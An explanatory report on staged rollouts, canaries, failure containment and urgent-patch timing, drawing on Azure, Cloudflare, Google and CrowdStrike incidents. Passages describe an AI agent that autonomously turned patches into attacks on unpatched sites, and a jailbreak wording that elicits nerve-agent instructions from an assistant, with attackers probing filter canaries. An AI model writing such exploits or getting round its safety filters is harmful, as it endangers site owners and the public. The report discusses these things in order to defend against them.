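On Microsoft's Azure cloud, it was also hard to tell which rollout had caused a fault, because more than 300 took place every day, often several on the same group of machines. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that collects faults from the whole cloud and first checks whether they exceed the normal level. Each fault then counts as a vote against every component updated shortly before it on the same machine. Faults that occurred before an update count in the component's favour, because the update cannot have caused them.

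Azure's Gandalf system has a fast part that examines the hour before and the hour after each update and decides in about five minutes. A slower part covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within the first hour, but one fault was discovered only after more than 32 hours. Even a 30-day window has a 26% chance of containing a trigger that occurs on average once every 100 days. If Gandalf detects a fault late in that window, the rollout may already be complete, since most rollouts apparently finished in less than 17 hours.

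Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time, and no bad rollout of that software caused a high-impact outage. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they left the early test and canary stages.

For the services that manage the cloud, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional rollouts. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 faults, or about 95%. Li and colleagues report 99.8%, apparently because they counted the two misses against all the rollouts, most of which had no fault.

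One of Gandalf's mistakes involved a latent defect. A faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate trouble. Failures began when a customer later updated an operating system that used the folder. Gandalf attributed them to the operating system update, which had triggered them, instead of the update that had deleted the folder.

Every change to code or configuration in production must pass Meta's newer system, the Service Health Checker. False alarms were the main problem in running it, because engineers who receive too many stop investigating. Over one year, Meta reduced the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen alarms and found the reported rate was only slightly too low.

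Part of the improvement came from letting teams try a new check on 30 days of past data before using it. Meta also improved the default checks, which most teams never change. KL and colleagues acknowledge that a company can reduce false alarms just by making every check less sensitive, but they give no figure for the bad releases that their checks let through.

### Choosing the size of each step

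A larger canary gives better data but harms more people if the release is bad, and running it longer delays every good release. According to the monitoring company New Relic, a Google engineer called this problem "the triangle of canarying". The third corner is the choice of measurements. Adding more can reveal more faults but also brings more noise.

Some companies use a fixed schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) cites Apple's App Store, which offers developers a seven-day phased release. The paper proposes setting a limit on the total harm a release may do, then calculating how large each stage can be while keeping the chance of exceeding that limit small.

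*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) suggests setting the limit on extra failures by multiplying the smallest regression worth detecting by the number of users needed to detect it. If a company wants to detect one extra failure per 1,000 users, and this takes 100,000 users, the limit is 100 extra failures. If early results suggest that the true figure could be ten per 1,000, the canary can include only 10,000 users before it reaches the limit. A smaller limit would save some users from failures, but the company might have to stop before it had enough data to judge the release.

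### Canaries that do not resemble the fleet

The calculations so far assume that the canary contains machines the fault can affect. Suppose a fault affects only machines with an old network card, which make up 1% of the fleet. A canary of 100 randomly chosen machines has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a canary of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the fault also requires a second, unrelated property that 1% of machines have, only one machine in 10,000 is vulnerable, and a canary must contain about 30,000 machines for the same 95% chance.

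An operator who knows which differences matter can do better by choosing a few machines of every type. The operator then needs to count failures separately for each type, because three failures among 300 machines are easy to overlook. Gandalf does this by reporting whether a fault is limited to machines with a particular hardware model or other attribute.

Incompatibility with some of the machines in use was among the most common problems that Gandalf caught. Teams had tested their updates with the latest hardware or software, but some machines had different hardware, operating systems or program libraries. Other faults appeared only after the early stages because one region had incompatible settings. Microsoft's later load tests of its email gateways also failed to match the machines in use, because they ran on weaker ones with fewer cores.

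A canary can become less representative over time if teams choose its location for convenience. Davidovič and Beyer warn against using Google's data to recommend the location where canaries run most smoothly. A team that followed such a recommendation would stop collecting evidence about the other locations, where the same release might behave differently.

A canary of only a few machines may handle so few requests that its error rate fluctuates by chance. Meta therefore lets teams skip some checks on the smallest canaries and apply them later, which reduces false alarms but exposes more machines before those checks begin.

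### Faults that appear only at full scale

Some faults depend on how much of the fleet has the new version. Suppose each request causes one database query in the old version and three in the new one, and all the machines share a database that can handle twice its current load. With 1% of the fleet on the new version, the load rises by only 2%. The load reaches the database's limit when half the fleet has the new version, and would triple by the end of the rollout.

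The canary makes three times as many database queries per request as the control from the start, so an operator who measures each version's use of shared systems can find this fault in the first ring. Comparing response times would give little warning, because both versions wait for the same database and slow down together.

Google's service can compare the systems behind the canary as well as the canary itself, if those systems have separate groups of machines for canary and control traffic. Meta uses past data to identify services that depend on the changing service or supply it, and runs their health checks too. This can reveal harm that the team releasing the change would not have thought to measure.

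A fault can also be too small to notice in any one cluster. If an update disables one machine in each of 1,000 clusters, each local team may mistake its failure for an ordinary hardware problem. Gandalf combines reports from all the clusters, so it can link the failures to the update, but only once the update has reached many clusters.

The last step of a rollout can be the riskiest for shared systems. In the 2019 framework, the automatic steps stop at 50% of users, and the release then goes to everyone in a single stage. That step doubles any extra load the new version creates. It also removes the control group, so engineers can compare the fleet only with its own earlier data.

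## What limits the damage when a defect gets past the rollout?

A defect that canaries miss does little harm if the program rejects the input that would trigger it. If the program fails anyway, the damage depends on how much of the fleet the failure reaches and how quickly staff can switch off the faulty part. These protections work even if nobody knows about the defect, but they can also fail.

### Fail stale, fail open or fail closed

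A program that checks its input also needs a defined response for when the check fails. Suppose a supermarket till receives a price list with a blank field. It can keep using yesterday's list, which engineers call failing stale. It can continue without the faulty part, for instance by letting cashiers type in prices, which is failing open. Or it can stop all sales, which is failing closed.

Failing stale is right when old data is nearly as good as new. Cloudflare rebuilt its bot-detection file every five minutes, so keeping the previous file in November 2025 would have done little harm. Under Cloudflare's new procedures, a server that can't read a new file keeps the old one, and if it has none, it fails open and lets the traffic through. Failing stale is riskier for a list of people who may enter a system, because yesterday's list would still let in an employee dismissed this morning.

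The saved copy may also be bad. On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door overwrote its "last known good" configuration with the faulty data. The blogger mohitmishra786 reports in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* that engineers had to modify the saved copy by hand before the long reload could begin. A company can keep several copies of different ages, but its engineers must then work out which one is good. They also need an alarm for old data, since a program that has failed stale otherwise looks healthy.

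Failing open suits a component the service can do without for a while. In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare identified two places where this would have helped in November. The code that read the file could have fallen back on tested default values, and the main traffic program could have let visitors through when the bot-detection module failed.

The choice of default matters. In November, Cloudflare's older traffic program gave every visitor a score of zero, so it in effect failed closed for customers who blocked low scores.

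Failing closed is right when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Google's Service Control, the program that crashed in June 2025, checks both permissions and quotas. Skipping the quota check for an hour would let some customers use more computing than they should, but skipping the permission check might let strangers read customers' data. One program may therefore need to fail open for one check and closed for another. Attackers who know that a security check fails open may also try to make it fail.

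Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025 both involved code that assumed its input would be valid. A command called `unwrap` stopped the company's servers in November, and programmers there are now forbidden to use it outside tests and build scripts. AI systems review all new code against such rules and send possible violations to a person. This should catch repeats of known mistakes. But a check for missing or oversized data won't detect a wrong value that looks plausible, such as a price of £1 instead of £10.

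### Separate copies and what they share

A company can also divide a service into cells, which are complete copies that each serve some of the customers and share no data. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) gives the example of a service with ten cells, where a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. With 100 cells the figure is 99%, but the company has more copies to operate.

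Cells help most when the trigger reaches only one of them. If Fastly had divided its customers among ten cells in 2021, each with its own copy of the settings, the customer's settings change that disabled 85% of the network would probably have disabled about a tenth of it. Cells don't protect against a defect triggered by a date, because the date reaches all of them at once.

A router also has to send each request to the right cell. AWS acknowledges that this router is a single point of failure and recommends keeping it as simple as possible. AWS's *Cell design* adds that cells should ideally share no databases or other resources, but that this isn't always possible.

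Traffic can spread a failure between copies that share nothing else. If one of three equal copies fails and its users move to the other two, each remaining copy receives 50% more traffic, so it must normally run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. With ten copies, the increase is 11%, and each can normally run at up to 90% of its capacity. The operator can avoid the surge by not moving the failed copy's users, but those users then have no service until it recovers.

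Google had this problem in London on 20 October 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). One of the region's three zones, which are separate groups of data centres, lost power. Users' programs and Google's own systems moved work to the other two zones and filled them. Some management services in the healthy zones also stalled because they were waiting for components in the zone without power. The disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes.

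Some Google services responded much faster than others. Dataflow, which processes large datasets, sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute and lost no data. AlloyDB, a database service, took up to 95 minutes to start switching some customers to their spare copies, even though Google had designed those databases to survive the loss of a zone.

Microsoft's traffic management has spread failures in a similar way. During the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, unhealthy servers dropped out and left traffic unevenly spread over the rest. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by The Stack that this caused intermittent problems even in partly healthy regions. ThousandEyes (2026) describes another case, on 2 April 2026, when a local infrastructure problem disrupted Microsoft 365 worldwide for a little over an hour. Microsoft ended that disruption by rerouting traffic, so traffic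 management can also be the remedy. In the November 2026 outage, the barriers between the gateways' regions had failed as well.

AWS expects an outage across several properly isolated cells to be as unlikely as one across several regions. Public cases are a poor test of this, because a failure that stays in one cell rarely makes the news. They are still a reason to ask what the cells share, including the software itself.

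Identical copies offer little protection against a defect they have in common. The London zone had two controllers for its emergency generators, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same faulty logic and used the same sensors, and neither started the generators. Microsoft did better with a gateway system of a different design, which kept Teams chats and meetings working for most of the November outage.

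### Kill switches and emergency access

A kill switch is a setting that makes a program skip one of its components. A feature flag can do the same job if the company leaves it in place after launch. Google's "red button" took 40 minutes to work everywhere in June 2025, and BTW Media points out that engineers had to distribute it through the impaired system. After a restart, a switch can take effect only if each copy of the program checks it before reading any policies, because a copy that reads the bad policy first will crash again before it reaches the switch.

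Switches can also cause failures. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), a configuration change on 19 May 2025 mistakenly disabled a feature flag in the system that runs virtual machines, causing problems that lasted eight hours and 42 minutes. The Stack reports that an emergency power-off system at a Microsoft data centre activated unexpectedly and cut power to some of the equipment.

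Staff must be able to reach the switch during the outage. In July 2019, Cloudflare's engineers lost time because they logged in through a product that was down. Graham-Cumming promised an emergency way to move the customers' control panel off the company's own network. Login problems slowed the recovery again in November 2025, when Cloudflare's security systems kept some employees from the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in either, because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed.

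Microsoft has had a similar circular dependency. The Stack describes an incident in which Azure Resource Manager, the gateway for managing Azure services, couldn't fetch the policies it needed to check who was allowed to use it.

Before its Code Orange programme, Cloudflare gave only a handful of people emergency access, with a limited set of tools. By May 2026 it had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. The drill seems more reassuring than the number of services, because Cloudflare already had a bypass in 2019 but few engineers had practised using it. The company doesn't report how long participants took to gain access. Wider emergency access also gives attackers more accounts to target, which may be why Cloudflare had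 kept the group small.

The London power failure left even less time to improvise, since the batteries were designed to last about five minutes. Staff tried to switch to another power supply by remote control, but the faulty controllers blocked the attempt. Staff eventually switched supplies, and power began to return an hour after the failure. They now practise the emergency procedure twice every shift.

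### Why an old change is harder to undo

Rolling back yesterday's release usually removes one day's work. Suppose the supermarket's new till program starts recording loyalty-card numbers in April, and head office introduces discounts based on them in June. If the chain returns to the March program in October, the discounts stop working, and the March program may be unable to read six months of sales records in the new format.

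The risk grows with the number of later changes. If each one has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of depending on the old change, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* later changes depends on it is 0.98ⁿ. This is about 90% after five changes, 36% after 50 and 2% after 200.

Engineers can instead remove only the faulty change and keep the changes made since. Microsoft did this in November 2026 when it restored the gateways' earlier connection-handling code. But this creates a new combination of old and new code, which needs its own testing and staged rollout while customers are already without service.

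A flag from the original release avoids this delay, provided the old code behind it still works. If nobody has used that code for a year, switching back to it is almost as risky as releasing something new. Keeping every flag would take a lot of work, but the work is easier to justify for a shared component such as a gateway, at least until it has been through its busiest season.

### Restarting without a second failure

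Servers that restart after an outage receive requests from all the users who are waiting. Suppose a service has 100 servers that can each handle 1,000 requests per second, and users send 80,000. If the first ten servers to restart receive all of them, each gets 8,000 requests per second and fails again. The operator can prevent this by admitting only 10,000 requests per second at first and raising the limit as more servers return. Most users keep seeing errors until then, but the recovery doesn't have to start again.

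Google's engineers also waited in London. Many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed repair, so the engineers held back other services that would have added to the load. They began to readmit traffic almost four hours after power started to return.

Random delays between retries also spread the load, but Google's Service Control lacked them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that such behaviour is hard to test because a system is seldom in the state that requires it.

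### Looking for the trigger in advance

Engineers can create rare states deliberately with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks whether the software fails on them. A fuzzer that left policy fields blank could have found Google's defect, and one that put random patterns in field 21 could have found CrowdStrike's.

Fuzzing can be useful without covering every combination. In the earlier example of a product with 30 on/off settings, if a bug needs only three particular settings, one random combination in eight will include them, so a thousand random tests will almost certainly find the bug. The chance that a thousand tests will find it falls to about 62% if the bug needs ten particular settings, and to roughly one in a million if it needs all 30.

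Besides fuzzing, Microsoft planned a safeguard for Azure Front Door called "Food Taster", which checks each change before it reaches the working servers. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the servers keep using their last good configuration if something goes wrong. Microsoft has since reported that its work on configuration changes and server resilience is complete, and it expects servers to recover from a typical crash in less than a second. Food Taster would have caught the 29 October fault only if it had kept running until the delayed cleanup.

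Load tests can expose triggers that depend on traffic, but the test machines must resemble the largest ones in use. In the earlier lock-contention example, a single 64-core machine with realistic traffic would reveal the problem. Cells make such tests more practical. AWS notes that simulating the whole load of a large service is too expensive to do regularly, but engineers can push a single cell past its breaking point.

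In fault injection, also called chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break part of a system, such as a server or a network connection, and check whether the rest keeps working. AWS recommends it for finding a cell's limits. It could also reveal a missing retry delay or a login page that depends on the failed service. An experiment on a live system can itself cause an outage, so a single cell is a sensible place to start.

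The evidence for fault injection is weaker than for fuzzing, for which Han and colleagues reported 15 previously unknown faults. The London failure shows that the value of fault injection depends heavily on which conditions engineers test. A routine generator test on 14 October had revealed a problem with one of the two main power feeds, so staff opened its circuit breaker for repairs. Six days later, a cable fault cut the other feed. The controllers still detected voltage on the disconnected feed and registered the site as having power.

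Each feed can be live or dead and its breaker open or closed, which gives four states per feed and 16 for the pair. The generators should start in the nine states where no live feed is connected. The faulty logic checked only for voltage, so it would have started them in four. A simulation of all 16 states would have exposed the failure to start in the other five, including the one that occurred. Google has since tested the generators by cutting the power supply, and it is checking the controllers at similar sites.

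## How fast should an urgent security or safety fix go out?

A company should hold back an urgent fix only while each extra hour of testing prevents more harm than it allows. During testing, every machine outside the canary still has the flaw, but shortening the test raises the chance that a bad fix reaches the whole fleet. If a fault in the fix would show within minutes, there is usually time for a short canary even during an attack.

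### A rule for the best delay

Suppose a company tries a fix on a very small canary, waits *T* hours, and then releases it to every other machine at once. Waiting costs *a* per machine-hour, which is the chance of an attack in that hour multiplied by the damage it would do. The fix is faulty with probability *q*, and a faulty fix causes a loss *L* on each machine it reaches. The canary reveals a fault after τ hours on average, and the chance that a fault is still hidden after *T* hours is e^(−*T*/τ). The expected cost per machine is therefore

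*aT* + *qL*e^(−*T*/τ).

The cost of waiting grows by *a* every hour. The expected loss from a bad fix shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly. Another hour stops being worthwhile when the two rates are equal, which happens when *a* = (*qL*/τ)e^(−*T*/τ). Solving for *T* gives the best delay:

*T* = τ ln(*qL*/(*a*τ)).

If *qL* is smaller than *a*τ, the formula gives a negative number, and the company should release the fix immediately.

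With invented figures of *q* = 0.01, *L* = 1,000 and τ = 2 hours, an immediate release has an expected cost of 10 per machine. If *a* is 0.5, the best delay is 2 ln 10, or 4.6 hours, which reduces the expected cost to 3.3. Waiting a whole day would cost 12, more than releasing the fix immediately. If *a* is 10, a single hour of waiting costs as much as the entire expected loss from a bad fix, so the company should release it immediately. Waiting reduces the expected cost only when *a* is below 5.

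The speed of detection matters more than the size of the loss. Doubling *L* adds only 1.4 hours to the best delay. But if *a* is 10 and a fault shows after three minutes on average instead of two hours, the best delay is nine minutes and the expected cost falls from 10 to 2. Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rule caused alerts in about three minutes, so a nine-minute canary could have caught it.

For very slow faults, the formula recommends releasing at once, because a few hours of waiting would reveal almost nothing.

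The model treats each machine's loss separately, although a hospital that loses every computer at once suffers more than one that loses them on different days. It has one waiting period instead of a series of rings. If the canary reveals a fault, machines stay exposed while engineers write a second fix, and the model omits that time. Nobody knows *q* or *a* precisely. The model also keeps *a* constant, a serious simplification because releasing a fix can itself make attacks more likely.

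### Patch timing in 2002

Customers who install other companies' software face the same choice, and they can let other customers go first. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) advised administrators to install a patch as soon as the expected cost of installing it was no higher than the expected cost of leaving the flaw open. This rule differs slightly from the one above. In the example with *a* = 0.5, the two costs are equal after 3.5 hours, while their total is lowest after 4.6 hours. The totals at those two times differ by only about 6%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

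The researchers examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws to find out how often patches were bad. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, or 18%. Three of the revised patches were faulty too. Half of the 20 problems were found within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the longest took 500. Co-author Adam Shostack summarised the result as about one patch in six replaced, mostly within 30 days.

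One of the 20 was a latent defect that customers could not have discovered by waiting ten days. A Microsoft patch did no harm for four months, until the company issued a large update for Windows 2000 and the patch disabled many parts of it.

Beattie and colleagues suggested patching after either ten or 30 days, because the discovery of bad patches seemed to slow down then. Twenty cases are little evidence for such exact numbers. The researchers also admitted in a footnote that their advice depends on other people not following it, because if everyone waits ten days, nobody finds the faults during that time. A vendor's staged rollout avoids this problem because the vendor decides who gets the patch first.

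Waiting ten days was more reasonable in 2002 than it is now. The researchers based their assumptions about attacks on an earlier study, which had found that attacks on a flaw peaked long after the patch came out.

### How a patch informs attackers

Attackers can often find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one and looking at the lines that changed. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes `exploit_agent`, a system that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server in 2026. Without human help, it compared versions of popular website software, worked out what each fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that still ran the old version. An AI working from a patch needs to read little more than the changes and the maker's notes, instead of searching the whole program for an unknown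 flaw.

Attackers can leave little time to install a fix, as they did with PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Researchers used AI to build working attacks on two PaperCut flaws within a day, according to OKdiario's summary of Google's report, *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026). Four days after the flaws became public, somebody attacked hundreds of organisations, probably with the help of a language model, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026). An organisation that waited ten days after the disclosure to install the fix would have been exposed to that campaign for six days.

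Most flaws are less urgent than the one in PaperCut. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by October 2026, but Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) cites a count of only 26 Microsoft flaws added that year to the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. That is less than 1% of the number fixed. The list can include older flaws and misses those whose attacks nobody has noticed, but the count suggests that *a* varies enormously between flaws, so a single waiting period for all patches makes little sense.

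A staged rollout makes the problem worse for software on customers' machines. An attacker who belongs to the first ring, or obtains a copy from someone who does, can study the fix while the last ring is still waiting for it. Waiting therefore becomes more dangerous as soon as the first outside customer gets the new version. A vendor can reduce this danger by doing most of the bake on its own computers, before attackers can see the patch. In the earlier example, it could test privately for 4.6 hours while *a* is 0.5, then release quickly when publication raises *a* to 10. This works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, and if the company's own machines resemble its customers'.

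Attackers learn less from a fix to software that runs only on the vendor's servers. They can send requests and study the replies, but they normally can't compare the old and new versions of the code.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's second global outage in three weeks began while its engineers were protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. TechInformed (2025) reports that the flaw let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. React's developers rated its severity 10.0, the highest possible score.

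Cloudflare had already released firewall rules against the attack. Its firewall inspects the part of each request that it holds in memory, which was then at most 128 kilobytes. Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts requests of up to one megabyte by default, so an attacker could presumably have hidden malicious content past the firewall's limit. Cloudflare's engineers began gradually rolling out an increase in that limit to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

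During this rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They used the global configuration system, which did not release changes in stages.

Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another group of rules, and the testing tool used it to run its test rules. To turn off the test rules, the engineers applied a kill switch to the "execute" rule. Cloudflare had used this switch successfully in earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the established procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule. The software correctly skipped the test rules, but then stopped with an error when it tried to store their results in an object that exists only if the rules have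 run.

The defect had been in the code for many years, but only in the older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program. It affected customers on that version who also used the company's standard set of firewall rules, and almost every request to their websites failed. Cloudflare first put the share affected at 28% of its web traffic, and later at 28% of the applications behind its network.

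The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

Cloudflare later linked the instant change to the need to get ahead of attackers. That need explains why the engineers were working on the firewall, but switching off an unused test tool was not urgent in itself. At worst, a slower switch-off would have delayed the larger limit for some customers. The larger limit was the urgent change, and it went out in stages without causing an outage, while the switch-off went everywhere within a minute. The errors began almost immediately, so a canary of a few minutes would probably have caught them if it had included customers who used the older program with the standard rules.

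After the outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. A freeze like this prevents new mistakes, but it can also delay the fix if another serious flaw appears in the meantime.

### The flood of patches in autumn 2026

Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes once a month. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) reports the Zero Day Initiative's counts of new security flaws: 208 in June 2026, 621 in July, 398 in August, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. Sophos' *October Patch Tuesday beats January ’25 record* (2025) counted 170 in October 2025, a record at the time.

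Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the rise to Microsoft's use of AI to search its own products for flaws, so it does not mean that Windows suddenly became less secure. The company's system has more than a hundred specialised AI agents that look for suspicious code and check whether an attacker could exploit it.

Finding flaws before attackers do improves security, but each fix changes code and can break something. Suppose each fix independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious trouble (an invented figure). A package of 170 fixes then has a 1.7% chance of containing at least one bad fix, and a package of 1,413 has a 13% chance. Tom's Guide reports in *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch in September to repair what that month's updates had broken.

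Large packages also combine fixes that should go out at different speeds. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws in the October release, and Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that US federal agencies had until 16 October to address it, three days after the patch appeared. An administrator who installs the whole package to close that one flaw also takes on the risk of all the other changes. Microsoft is testing "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the environments they affect, so that administrators can see which ones are urgent for them. The cohorts help administrators decide when to install a package but don't reduce the number of changes in it.

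Releasing more often can make each release smaller. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026), several browser makers, including Google and Mozilla, now release every two weeks, twice as often as before. They have less time to observe each version in limited release, but fewer changes to search through when something breaks.

### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

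Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic control, banks and other services. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, attributed them to "a flood of software fixes gone wrong". In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said the outages came from many organisations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. In the same article, Senator Mark Warner said AI was finding flaws so fast that companies felt great pressure to patch them immediately.

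The organisations' own accounts give this explanation little support. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* collects most of them.

| Organisation and date | Its own explanation | Was a hurried security patch the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Latent defect from a fix released in stages from July, exposed by load | No |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Data flood after routine replacement of a copper line | No |
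| Workday, 13 November | Test of its disaster recovery site, which connected to live databases | No |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in a system on its own premises | Not known |
| United Airlines, 16 November | No detailed cause; no sign of a cyberattack | Not known |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | Trouble during "scheduled routine maintenance" | Possibly a patch, but a scheduled one |
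| Apple, 17 November | An internal update, with no details of its purpose | Not known |

None of the seven outages was attributed to a hurried security patch. The closest case is the National Security Agency's, where a source in Congress described the work as ordinary patching, but the agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Apple's update might have contained security fixes. At least three of the outages had other causes.

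The accounts are incomplete, and organisations have reasons to say little. Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics specialist at Purdue University, told the Los Angeles Times that some may fear shareholder lawsuits. He also found it odd that companies ruled out an attack before they knew the cause. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, called coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency. The article gives no calculation to support this, which would require knowing how many outages occur in an ordinary week. Journalists were probably also quicker to report failures after the first two.

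The FAA's outage was not about security, but it is relevant to rollouts because a change at one site harmed sites that had not changed. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that technicians were replacing an old copper line in El Dorado, Arkansas, because its supplier planned to discontinue it. The work seemed to set off trouble in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the country's 22 main control centres. Amarillo had operated normally for the three weeks before the outage, with no sign of the problem.

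L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the network, later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. The FAA had not confirmed this when KSL published *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that the head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the equipment's maker, disagreed, saying that the equipment had worked as L3Harris configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on.

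The November outages are weak evidence for Warner's broader concern, but the concern is still reasonable. Microsoft's September patches show that security fixes can break things, and larger monthly packages give administrators more to test in the same time.

### Going fast without going everywhere at once

Suppose the supermarket chain learns that attackers are stealing card numbers through a flaw in its tills. The chain can try the fix on ten tills for ten minutes, check that they still take payments, and then send it to all 4,000. The short canary would miss a rare fault, but it would catch the most damaging kind, one that stops every till.

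It can also patch the most exposed machines first. The formula gives each machine its own best delay because *a* differs between machines. A till connected to the internet might need the fix within minutes, while one that works only on the shop's internal network can wait several hours to see whether the fix causes problems on the others. However, the most exposed machines may also be the most important.

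A temporary mitigation reduces the danger while the permanent fix bakes. The chain could switch off the feature that contains the flaw, or block the kind of message attackers send to it. If this stops 90% of attacks, *a* falls from 10 to 1, and the best delay for the permanent fix rises from zero to 3.2 hours with the earlier values of *q*, *L* and τ. Cloudflare's firewall rules provided a temporary mitigation for customers who had not yet updated React.

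But a mitigation is also a change, and people often make it in a hurry. Even a switch built for emergencies can cause an outage, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025. Engineers should prepare common mitigations in advance, test the switches on every type of rule they might have to disable, and try each one at a single site before using it everywhere.

Some changes still need a separate fast path. To keep it from becoming the normal way to release changes, as it did at Cloudflare, a company can require evidence of an active attack and approval from someone who did not write the change. The fast path should include only the urgent fix, not other improvements that happen to be ready. It should also keep an automatic canary, even if it lasts only five minutes, because people under pressure are poor judges of which changes are harmless. If staff use the fast path every day, either the criteria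 are too loose or the ordinary rollout is too slow.

### Urgent changes to an AI system's filters or instructions

A company that runs an AI assistant can change the assistant's behavior without releasing a new model. It can edit the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or adjust the filters that block some requests and answers. Both changes can reach every user within seconds, like a Cloudflare firewall rule.

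Suppose users discover a wording that gets the assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent. The company writes a filter against it, but the filter also blocks farmers' questions about pesticides. A canary release would reveal this kind of fault quickly. If the old filters block 2% of conversations and the new ones block 6%, a thousand conversations will contain about 60 blocks instead of 20. In a service with ten million conversations a day, a 1% canary would collect a thousand in under 15 minutes. Someone still has to read a sample of the blocked requests, because some of the extra blocks are intended. The company could also start with a dry run.

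New instructions are harder to judge. An instruction to be careful about chemicals applies to every conversation, and it might make answers about medicines vaguer without causing any error messages. Suppose such a fault takes 48 hours to notice on average, with *a* = 0.5 and *qL* = 10 as before. Under the rule, the company should then release the instructions immediately, because the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of finding the fault. If the company first installs a narrow filter that stops 90% of the dangerous requests, *a* falls to 0.05, and the best delay for the new instructions becomes almost three days. The narrow filter should therefore go out first, after a short canary, and the broader instructions can follow after a longer one.

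Attackers learn less from these filter changes than from a patch, because they don't receive the filter's code. They can still work out what changed by comparing replies from accounts inside and outside the canary, and the old attack wording still works from accounts outside it.

*a* is also harder to estimate for a weapon than for a stolen card number. Most of a weapon's victims are not the company's customers, so the harm to them won't show up in its complaints or sales, whereas the effects of a filter that annoys paying users soon will. A company that counts only the harm it can measure will tend to wait too long.

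## Does letting customers choose when to update keep a fleet from failing together?

Letting customers choose when to update can keep part of a fleet running when a new version fails, but only if some customers still run a version without the defect. The choice also has to cover every kind of change. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could choose which version of its sensor to run, but they had no such choice over the content update that crashed it.

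### How customers hold back

Version pinning is the strictest method. A customer that pins version 5.2 of a program stays on 5.2 until it decides to move.

A customer can also choose to stay a fixed number of releases behind the newest. Engineers call the newest release N, the one before it N-1 and the one before that N-2. A machine with an N-1 policy installs each release automatically when the next one comes out. A hospital could combine these policies into its own rings, with test computers on N, office computers on N-1 and operating theatre computers on N-2.

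A maintenance window restricts updates to certain hours, such as Sunday from two to four in the morning, when a failure would disturb few people and staff are ready for it. But if thousands of customers choose the same window, their machines still update together.

### What CrowdStrike's customers could and could not control

Before the outage, CrowdStrike's customers could run the latest sensor version (N) on some parts of their fleets and either of the two previous versions (N-1 and N-2) on others. Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* gives N-1 as the default, which is usually not much more than 30 days old. According to the college, CrowdStrike recommends that customers stay within N-2 to keep its breach warranty.

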